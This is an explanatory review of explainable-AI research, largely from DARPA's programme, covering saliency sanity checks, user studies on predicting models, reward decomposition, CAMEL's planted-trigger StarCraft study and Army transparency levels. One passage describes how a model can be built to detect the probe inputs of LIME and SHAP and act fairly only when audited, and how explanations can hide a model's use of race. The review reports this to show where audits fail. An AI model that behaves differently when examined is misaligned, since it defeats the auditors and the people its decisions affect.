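Network dissection looks for concepts inside the network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who described it in *Network Dissection* (2017), used a large collection of pictures in which people had marked the pixels that belong to concepts such as "wheel" or "grass". For each neuron (strictly, each filter in a layer), the software finds a threshold that its activity exceeds only 0.5 per cent of the time. It marks the areas above the threshold in every picture and compares them with the areas that people marked for each concept:

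$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If a neuron is active over 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,500, and the two overlap on 500, the combined area is 2,000 pixels and the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The researchers counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient because a neuron could count as a wheel detector even if most of its activity fell on other things.

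Raytheon BBN's team in DARPA's programme wanted to turn such names into sentences. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Dissection alone cannot justify the word "because". It can show that a neuron responds to wheels, but showing that the neuron affected the label would require a further test, such as switching it off. The method can also find only concepts that people have marked in advance, so for military use someone would have to outline launch tubes in many pictures.

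### Bayesian teaching: choosing examples

The Rutgers team in DARPA's programme treated explanation as a kind of teaching, using software that picks the training examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a network that labels photographs. In one case, the network labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and the software explained this by showing two pictures of flagpoles and two of barns.

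The probability of choosing a set of examples *E* depends on how strongly it would push a simulated learner towards the model's label *y* for the picture *d*:

$$P(E\mid y,d)=\frac{f_L(y\mid E,d)}{\sum_{E'}f_L(y\mid E',d)}, \qquad f_L(y\mid E,d)=\frac{f(d\mid E_y)}{f(d\mid E_y)+f(d\mid E_{alt})}$$

The second formula compares how well the picture fits the examples of the model's label with how well it fits those of the alternative. If the picture fits the flagpole examples nine times as well as the barn examples, the learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.9. Yang and colleagues counted a set of examples as helpful if this probability was above 0.8. Each picture had about 100 billion possible sets, so they searched a sample of about a million.

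The simulated learner was another copy of the network, used in place of a person. The researchers checked whether the network was a reasonable substitute and found that the same categories tended to be hard for both.

More seriously, the method leads the learner to the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. Someone trying to predict the model needs this, but an analyst deciding whether to believe the label might be worse off, because four well-chosen examples of flagpoles could make a wrong answer look reasonable.

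The Rutgers team also applied the method to pixels, which produced a heat map. The software covered each picture with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network's confidence in its label stayed high. Yang and colleagues note that this is mathematically equivalent to an existing heat-map technique.

### Do the explanations describe the model?

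If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the new heat map with the original after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real link between images and labels to learn.

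Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed as the researchers randomised the network. Guided Backpropagation, which produces much sharper maps, did badly because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the layers closest to the decision. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. An outline of a truck looks like a convincing explanation for the label "truck", so users would probably not have noticed the problem.

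Later work has cast doubt on the test without showing that heat maps are reliable in general. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the failures came from the choice of tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that uninformative maps can score well, so a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model would respond to a change in its input. They found that once the question is specific, running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs can work better. An analyst worried about the parade ground could have the software replace it with a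 field and classify the picture again.

Explanations can also be designed to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which their participants considered unacceptable. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but left out race and gender, using correlated factors instead. People with knowledge of the law were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that revealed its use of race and gender.

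*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to deceive both methods. Because they rely on altered inputs that look unnatural, a dishonest developer can build a model that detects such inputs and gives unbiased results on them, while discriminating on real cases. An agency that buys a classifier and checks it with these tools could therefore miss the discrimination.

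Another remedy is to train the model to rely on the evidence people would expect. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on Raytheon BBN's DARPA project, describes collecting maps of the areas people thought important and training a question-answering model to depend on the same areas. Maps for just 6 per cent of the training pictures raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent, against 41.2 per cent for earlier methods with the same basic design, on a benchmark that penalises models that guess from the wording of the question.

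*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

### Predicting a question-answering model

Much of the early user testing involved visual question answering, in which a model answers a typed question about a picture, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The task is a reasonable substitute for an analyst's search through images, although the pictures showed everyday scenes.

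In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether a visual question answering (VQA) model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The explanations were Grad-CAM maps, attention maps and a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. The paper lists DARPA among its funders but doesn't name the explainable AI programme.

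None of the explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in either task, but feedback during practice helped in both. Without feedback, people predicted whether the model would be right or wrong with 62.7 per cent accuracy, when always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.3 per cent. Feedback added about 13 percentage points. It also raised their accuracy in predicting the model's exact answers from 21.3 to 51.1 per cent. After 50 examples, people had noticed, for instance, that the model nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?"

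This result is awkward for DARPA, which had chosen not to fund research on building trust through a system's track record. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

Other teams got more encouraging results. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), which Gunning and Aha cite as part of the Berkeley team's work, also asked people to guess whether a model had answered correctly. Half the model's answers were right, and people guessed better with explanations than without. However, participants could see the correct answer to each question, which an analyst does not have. They could not see the model's answer, but an explanation that pointed to the wrong object could reveal the error.

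SRI International's team ran a larger experiment without this advantage, with funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) describes how 90 people, in six groups of 15, predicted whether the model would answer correctly over about 10,500 trials. A control group saw no explanations, and the other groups saw various kinds, including attention maps, sentences and outlines of objects.

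Explanations improved these predictions, but the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong. This is the most favourable pattern for anyone hoping that explanations will expose errors, and it is consistent with DARPA's summary of its programme. However, the significance test appears to have compared trials rather than people. Each person contributed dozens of trials or more, so the evidence is weaker than the very small *p*-values suggest.

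Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. The explanations that people found helpful were therefore more likely to mislead them when the model made a mistake.

Explanations also slowed participants in the experiment. In sessions of up to an hour, people in the control group completed about 275 trials each. Those who saw every kind of explanation completed about 56 and predicted no better than the other explanation groups. They spent some of the extra time rating the explanations, but participants also reported too much information and explanations that contradicted each other.

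Some of the explanations would be hard to reproduce in the field. Their sentences were descriptions that people had already written for a research dataset, and the software selected the ones that matched the areas the model attended to. New drone footage would have no such descriptions. Because people wrote the sentences, a sentence could also describe a region correctly even if the model had misread it.

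### Learning what a model is good at

DARPA's definition of explainability includes knowing a model's general strengths and weaknesses, and the results on this are somewhat better. A follow-up, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), asked people to rank how well a model handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. The paper names no funder, but several of its authors worked on SRI's earlier study. The researchers tested two models, each with ten people who saw attention maps and ten who did not.

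By the end of 100 trials, the correlation between people's rankings and the true order for the older model was 0.76 without heat maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the newer model, it was 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them. That effect is large, but the groups were tiny. The newer model's control group also did worse than the older model's, even though both models had the same order of strengths, so some of the apparent gain may come from an unusually weak control group.

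The BBN team tried a much simpler method. They studied a question-answering model's record and wrote a short guide by hand. It told people, for example, that the model was almost always right if the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. Ferguson and colleagues report that the guide raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 61.4 to 63.9 per cent. The gain is small, but the guide is easy to display and quick to read. Explanations of individual answers had also only slightly affected how well people predicted whether the model would succeed on a particular example.

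The same team found a larger effect when it used explanations to teach people about the world rather than the model. Volunteers learned to tell similar bird species apart and then took a test from memory. Those trained without explanations scored 71.1 per cent, those shown Grad-CAM maps scored 74.3 per cent, and those shown counterfactual explanations scored 78.8 per cent. Counterfactual explanations show the small area of a picture that would change the label if it were replaced with one from another species. An agency could use this method to train analysts to distinguish similar vehicles. The test did not measure how people would respond to a classifier's advice.

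### Catching errors at the cost of doubting right answers

The Rutgers experiment on Bayesian teaching shows most clearly what people gain and lose when explanations make them more sceptical. Yang and colleagues analysed results from 631 online participants, who looked at 150 pictures and predicted which of two labels a "robot" would give each one. The robot was a network that labelled 50 of the pictures correctly and 100 incorrectly. Participants received no feedback.

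| Predictions that were correct | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. It was strongest for familiar categories, where people were confident of the right answer and did not expect the network to get it wrong. Explanations made them more willing to expect mistakes, so they predicted more of the network's errors but fewer of its correct answers.

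The overall improvement depends on the unusual mix of pictures, two-thirds of which the network got wrong. If people recognised the network's right and wrong answers at the same rates when it was right 80 per cent of the time, explanations would lower the accuracy of their predictions from 74.7 to 71.9 per cent. Explanations would make no overall difference with a network that was right about 64 per cent of the time. People might become less suspicious of a better network, and spotting an extra error may be worth several false alarms. Even so, the overall figure of 55 per cent is not a sound estimate of what explanations would do for a classifier that an agency would use.

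Explanations still made people somewhat better at predicting when the network would be right. Without explanations, people expected a correct label on 85 per cent of the pictures that the network got right and 67 per cent of those it got wrong, a gap of 18 percentage points. With explanations, the gap was 23 points. Most of the change was a general increase in suspicion, and a smaller part was an improved ability to tell when the network would be wrong.

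Heat maps made people more likely to expect errors throughout. Helpful examples improved people's predictions when the network was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. This fits the worry that well-chosen examples mainly make the model's answers look natural. In a separate test, people preferred the helpful examples to random or misleading ones.

### From prediction to reliance

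All these experiments asked people about the model, but none gave people advice and recorded whether they followed it. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to an analyst's work. Most of its authors were at Texas A&M University, including Xia Hu, who led the university's team in DARPA's programme.

Participants reviewed a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and chose 12 true ones to share. Some worked alone, and some had an AI assistant that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Others had the same assistant with explanations: heat maps of important words, scores for the importance of related articles and their sources, or both. Some of the source scores came from a surrogate, a set of 60 decision trees fitted to imitate a neural network. The analysis covered 201 people.

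People who worked alone chose true stories 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for those who had the assistant and all the explanations, a difference of borderline significance. The explanations did not significantly improve on the assistant alone. People using the full system scored about the same as the assistant did by itself, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because people could skip stories.

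Explanations also did not significantly improve people's predictions of the assistant's verdicts, but people did learn something from them about how it worked. In the word-map group, 63.5 per cent mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9 per cent of those who saw no explanation. One participant wrote that they thought they understood the assistant until they had to predict its answers, and then got perhaps one in four right.

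The word maps reduced reliance on the assistant. People who saw them agreed with it at a rate of 0.51, compared with about 0.70 in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as an appropriate response to an assistant that seemed to judge stories by keywords alone, and the paper's title presents it as preventing overtrust.

The results support a less favourable reading. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time, but people in the word-map group put its accuracy at 46 per cent on average, and even those who saw no explanations put it at only 53 per cent. Because people already underestimated the assistant without explanations, losing more trust would have made their estimates less accurate. Someone who accepted all the right advice and refused all the wrong advice would have agreed with the assistant about three-quarters of the time, far more often than the word-map group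 did. Part of the fall in agreement may have another cause, since the measure counted agreement only when people had opened the assistant's prediction, and the word-map group opened it less often than the group with all the explanations. The paper does not report agreement separately for right and wrong predictions, which a test of calibration needs.

The order in which people see a system's errors can also affect their trust in it. Nourani, King and Ragan, in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (2020), showed people an image classifier with explanations and kept its accuracy constant. Experts who saw its mistakes early trusted it less afterwards, while novices relied on it too much because they could not recognise its errors.

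*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, describes a later experiment that separated understanding from reliance. Co-author Vibhav Gogate led the University of Texas at Dallas team in DARPA's programme. Participants used software that recognises activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks had followed kitchen rules. The software was good at checking some rules and bad at others, and the researchers varied which kind of rule participants saw first and whether they saw explanations.

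People who saw the software's strengths first formed a more accurate picture of what it could do, but they made significantly more errors because they tended to go along with it even when it was wrong. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it, relied more on their own judgement and made fewer errors. The group with the better mental model therefore performed worse, contrary to what DARPA's psychology team had expected.

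## Explaining an autonomous agent to its operator: game, drone and driving studies

The operator of an autonomous vehicle has to decide which jobs to give it next. An image classifier's label depends only on the image it is given, but a drone may turn left to avoid a threat it would otherwise have met several minutes later. Explaining the turn means explaining what the drone's software predicted, and a heat map of the current camera image reveals little about that. Several teams in DARPA's programme worked on this problem, using video games and simulators instead of real missions.

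### Splitting up the expected reward

The game-playing agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives points for the results and adjusts itself to earn more. In each situation *s*, the agent estimates the total reward that would follow from each possible action *a*:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward, the later terms are the rewards from subsequent decisions, and 𝔼 means the average over all possible outcomes. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, 100 points received ten decisions from now add about 35 to the estimate. Once training ends, the agent takes whichever action has the highest value. If turning left has a value of 7 and turning right a value of 6, the operator can see that the agent prefers left but not why.

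Oregon State University's team recovered part of the reason with reward decomposition. Designers usually award points for several kinds of event. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, kept those kinds separate during training. If the reward for each decision is a sum of components *c*, the long-run estimate is a sum of the same components:

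$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent learns an estimate for each component of the reward and adds these estimates to choose an action. Earlier researchers had split rewards this way to speed up learning, but the Oregon State team showed users the components as bars.

In an invented example, an agent must choose between two actions:

| Expected reward | Enemy damage | Own losses | Territory | Total |
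|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| Action B | 3 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| A minus B | +5 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

The agent expected A to score 5 points better on damage and 4 points worse on losses and territory combined. The damage advantage outweighs the combined disadvantage, so it is enough on its own to explain the choice.

The bars also let an operator disagree with specific parts of the agent's decision. An operator who values territory more than the designers did might prefer B, even if every forecast is right. The forecast of damage might also be too high. If A would really earn only 6 points for damage, its total would be 5 and the agent should have chosen B. The bars would still show 8, because they show the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. They also don't show which events the agent expects or why its network estimated 8.

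### The Oregon State experiment

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game to test the bars on people. The agent controlled a tank and, at each decision, had to attack something in one of the four quarters of the map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The agent's reward had six components, such as damage to an enemy fort and destruction of a friendly one, and the agent trained on 30,000 games.

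The researchers recruited 124 people at the university who had never taken an AI course. Most had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. In a two-hour session, each participant went through the same 14 decisions, predicting the agent's target and then seeing what it attacked. One group also saw reward bars after each decision, another saw heat maps, another saw both and a control group saw neither. The software made the heat maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each component's estimate changed.

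At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their answers. People who saw both the bars and the heat maps scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012) and the heat maps a marginal one (*p* = 0.086). People also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the heat maps.

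The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had made some random moves to try new things, and some of those moves hit allies. Its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. The fault was hard to spot by watching the finished agent play, because it appeared never to attack an ally if it had another option. All eight participants who described the fault had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

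The predictions were less encouraging, since accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next and no group improved over the session. In two cases where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. In one of those cases, everyone who saw only the bars got it wrong, apparently because they didn't know how much weight the agent gave to its own health. In four easy cases, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any help.

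On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. A control participant could reason that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with bars and maps tried to take everything into account. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though the limit for nearly every decision was 8 minutes, longer than most operators would have.

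The group that could describe the agent best was therefore not reliably better at predicting what it would do. Participants could not hand control to the agent or take it back, so the experiment also does not show whether being able to describe an agent better helps people decide when to delegate to it.

### Heat maps of game-playing agents

Heat maps are harder to interpret for an agent than for a classifier because the viewer has to supply the agent's purpose. If a map highlights an enemy, the agent may be avoiding it, chasing it or using it as a landmark. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game. For example, if the agent is avoiding the enemy,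 moving the enemy should change the agent's route. After testing three kinds of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

Combining heat maps with reward decomposition does not remove the problem. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that had just earned points for filling a hole. The heat map for that component of its value highlighted the scoreboard, which displays the points but has no part in earning them. An operator would probably recognise this mistake, but a map that wrongly highlighted a nearby enemy would be much more convincing. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use heat maps of such agents mainly for exploration, and only two earlier studies had analysed them quantitatively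 and systematically.

### CAMEL and the agent that had memorised its moves

Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, applied its method, Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL), to game-playing agents. CAMEL experiments on a trained model by varying concepts that a user would recognise, such as the number of enemies nearby, and fits a causal model to the agent's responses. The software can then search the causal model for changes that would have led to another action.

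Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) began with Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, they recount that their agent seemed to play with some skill. It would head towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment. They hoped to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", backed by a test showing that the agent would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

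The software could not produce any sensible explanations, and after much debugging the team began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. To test it, they removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the change made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and cannot say what he would do in a different scene.

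A tool that generated plausible explanations of the agent's behaviour could easily have hidden this. An explanation such as "It turned to avoid the enemy" would have matched what a viewer saw and made the agent look far more dependable than it was. The failure to find an explanation was useful evidence once the team had ruled out faults in its own software.

Other agents were also brittle. The team trained two kinds of agent on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game designed to offer many variations. One then coped with 90 per cent of new variants, and the other with 80 per cent. The second used the same learning method as the Amidar agent. In a simpler task, balancing a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, the first method succeeded in 92 per cent of tests and the second in 82 per cent. An operator who relies on either agent in new conditions would want to know in which of them it fails.

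Deciding which causes an explanation should mention is hard even when the agent is consistent. Druce and colleagues describe a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the person if they had worn brighter clothes, but its inputs are pixels, not clothes. Changing pixels and drawing conclusions about clothing can be misleading, so the team built its causal model from variables at the level of clothing, height and position. This makes the model a surrogate, which can miss anything its variables leave out.

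There are also usually many changes that would have altered the agent's action, some large and some in combination, and ranking them is difficult. The team illustrated this with an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody waters them. The gardener could have saved them and so could the Queen of England, but only the gardener's failure seems relevant. CAMEL's causal model had no general way of making that judgement.

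### The StarCraft II study

The team's main user study used StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The first scenario was too complicated to explain in about an hour to someone outside AI, so the final study used a small custom game. Druce and colleagues describe a map in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three alien attackers. The player can control both groups or give one to an AI, and scores points for surviving marines and for the condition of a supply depot.

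The researchers planted triggers that made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. One trigger made it stop attacking and walk its marines towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and an odd number of marines. Players therefore had good reason to learn when to use the AI and when to leave it off, so the study tested reliance directly.

Participants had 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying CAMEL's explanations. The interface replayed recorded games and let participants select any of the AI's actions to see which factors had caused it, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in the top half of the map.

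After the explanations, participants had better mental models and scored higher. They got better at choosing when to switch the AI on and found ways around its weaknesses. Some used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the AI would keep fighting. These results are much closer to DARPA's aim than a higher trust rating, because people relied on the AI more selectively and performed better. Druce and colleagues leave the full findings to another publication and give neither the number of participants nor the size of the gains, so readers cannot judge from this paper how large or certain the effect was.

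Participants' existing beliefs about the AI were hard to change. Some saw a few failures, decided the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it worked in about two-thirds of the waves. Others described its simple behaviour in human terms. For instance, they said it was scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was attacking whatever was nearest.

Some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. An accurate explanation of a machine that behaves strangely may well sound implausible, as a rule involving an odd number of marines does. Developers who choose explanations by how satisfying users find them would probably discard such a rule, even though these players needed to know it.

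### Could practice explain the improvement?

As far as Druce and colleagues report, everyone in the StarCraft study saw the explanations last, and they describe no control group that kept playing without explanations. By the final round, participants had more experience of the map and had already watched the AI fail, so some would probably have improved without the explanations.

The results of the middle round weaken this objection somewhat. Participants had also gained practice between playing alone and playing with the unexplained AI, but the team found no evidence that their mental models or performance improved significantly. If practice were the main cause, some of the gain should have appeared there. But the middle round also introduced an unfamiliar partner that failed in a third of the waves, which could have lost participants as many points as practice gained them. A study with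 few participants could also miss a modest improvement.

The luring tactic is better evidence that the explanations helped. Practice alone would make players quicker at moving marines, but it would not easily reveal that the AI failed when an enemy was in a particular corner and the number of marines was odd. Players who worked around that combination had probably learned about it from CAMEL.

However, they had help from an experimenter, who led them through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour. The replays and coaching might have taught them something even without the causal explanations. To separate these effects, the team would have needed a second group that spent the same time reviewing the same games with an experimenter, but without the explanations.

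The planted triggers also made the task unusually suitable for CAMEL, because each was a definite rule about things that players could see and partly control. The Amidar agent's failures followed no such rule. The study is therefore good evidence that people can use a clear explanation of a clear weakness, but much weaker evidence that software can find such a weakness in an agent whose faults were not planted.

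### Reviewing an agent's decisions step by step

Oregon State's later work addressed both gaps by comparing two groups directly and using faults that nobody had planted. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that lacks a coherent model of its world. The team built an agent that predicts how a game will develop, using a simplified version of StarCraft II in which two AI players buy units every 30 seconds. The agent searches through possible moves and replies before it acts, and users can inspect the search tree to see what it predicted.

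The team first compared this agent with one that did not look ahead, assigning 11 students to each. Students with the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 students with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five in the other group. But the tree gave students more to comment on, so the count is better evidence that they used the explanation than that they understood the agent.

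The researchers saw that these participants had to invent a method of assessing the agent as well as assess it, so the team adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. An assessor learns the agent's objective, predicts what should happen next, watches what happens, explains why, and writes down the conclusions. Predicting first was meant to stop people from passively going along with whatever the agent did.

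In a later experiment, people with experience of strategy games looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some used the review process. Those who did found a significantly larger share of the flaws, and a significantly larger share of what they reported was correct. The second result is particularly useful because someone who distrusts everything would also find many flaws, but would report many that do not exist.

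This is one of the better results for the kind of review DARPA had in mind for its operators. Both groups had explanations, so the result measures the benefit of a procedure. It suggests an agency should budget for training and review time as well as explanation software. The participants looked for flaws without time pressure, and an operator in the middle of a mission could not work through the same steps.

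### COGLE and the drone operator

PARC's project applied similar ideas to a simulated drone through a system called COGLE, short for common ground learning and explanation. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes the drone's task as delivering supplies to units in mountainous terrain. "Common ground" here means a vocabulary that the drone's software and its operator use in the same way. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that the team built this vocabulary from terms that people understand and terms that the machine can process.

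COGLE had three layers. A neural network learned to fly the missions, a cognitive model translated what the network had learned into ideas that people use, and an interface presented the explanations. Gunning and Aha describe one part of the interface that drew the drone's route on a map and divided it into segments, each with its own explanation. This could make a long flight much easier to review, because the operator would not have to ask about every small course correction. Another part let users examine what the drone could do competently and predict how it would perform on a mission. This is more relevant to the decision an operator has to make than an explanation of a single turn.

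PARC planned to evaluate COGLE with drone operators and analysts, who are closer to DARPA's intended users than students or online workers. Gunning and Aha wrote before that evaluation, so they could describe how the explanations were supposed to help but not whether they did.

Supervising several drones leaves less time for each explanation. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) drew on user studies to recommend leaving out operational details, adjusting the level of detail, and using icons and animations rather than text. It also advised designers to prioritise behaviour that could endanger the mission, and to let users check the information in an explanation for themselves. The advice fits the Oregon State experiment, where people with the most information sometimes made the worst predictions. US Army studies of several vehicles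 also examined how much an agent should reveal.

### A car that takes advice

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a driving model to describe its behaviour in sentences such as "The car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane". Such explanations tended to mention common objects and miss rarer ones that mattered more, such as construction cones. *Grounding Human To Vehicle Advice for Self Driving Vehicles* (2019) then described a model that could take a person's advice about what to do and where to look.

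Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) combined the two abilities in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*. One part of their model identifies objects in the camera image, another writes an observation, such as "the road is wet", and a third turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down". A controller then uses the command to plan the car's path and speed. People supplied the links between observations and commands during training.

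The order of these steps affects how faithful the explanation is, because the observation leads to a command that feeds into the controller. But the controller also receives information directly from the image, so the sentence may not be the whole reason for what the car does.

The added structure did not reduce accuracy. The researchers compared the model's planned path over the next three seconds with a human driver's path. When the models were also given the car's speed, the median error was 0.65 metres, compared with 1.35 metres for a similar model that took only simple commands such as turning or parking. Most of the improvement came from the observation-to-action rules, and the rest came from better recognition of objects.

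Kim and colleagues then put the model in a driving simulator and tested whether explanations and advice affected trust. They recruited 20 people online who knew US driving rules. Ten watched the car without explanations. The other ten watched it with explanations, given as heat maps and sentences, and then saw it before and after it received advice. The questionnaire asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5 and to describe why the system had failed. The car did not stop for a red light in heavy rain or for a stop marking on the road. When the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often.

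Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car accept advice raised it considerably more. With ten people in each group, the small difference could easily be due to chance. The larger increase came from the same ten people, who had just seen the car drive better, so they may have been responding to its driving as much as to its acceptance of advice.

It is also doubtful that they should have trusted the car more. The advice told the car something it had failed to observe, and nothing in the test showed that it would notice the next red light in the rain. A passenger who is watching the road could reasonably trust such a car more, since they could correct it, but the failures were a reason for a passenger who is not watching to trust it less. A single trust rating cannot separate these two cases.

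## The US Army's studies of how much an agent should reveal

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory simulated an agent, prepared its explanations themselves and varied how much of each explanation the operator saw. They could therefore test explanations on people without first getting them out of a trained agent, which the teams working on games, drones and driving had to do. The laboratory's work comes from human factors, the study of how people use machines. A team led by Jessie Chen published its model of "agent transparency" in April 2014, more than two years before DARPA invited proposals for its programme.

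The US military wanted one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles. Such an operator needs enough information to judge a plan but has little time to read it.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. By this definition, a designer can make an agent more transparent without simplifying its software.

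Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In Endsley's theory, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The SAT model sorts the information an agent can display into three matching levels. In this invented example, an agent advises an operator to reroute a supply convoy:

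| Level | What the display covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes | Leave the valley road and take the eastern road to the depot. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | There is dense fog in the valley. The eastern road is longer, but every vehicle has enough fuel. |
| 3 | The expected result, the chance of success and any uncertainty | The convoy should arrive 20 minutes late. The fog may clear sooner than forecast. |

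Suppose the operator has just read a report of an ambush on the eastern road. She cannot tell from Level 1 alone whether the agent took the ambush into account. Level 2 shows that the agent considered fog and fuel but not the enemy, which gives her a good reason to refuse. Level 3 helps her decide whether to wait for the fog to clear.

In Endsley's theory, each kind of awareness depends on the one before it. Chen and colleagues did not require the information on a display to build up in the same way. They suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result. In a 2017 review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara notes that this suggestion had not been tested.

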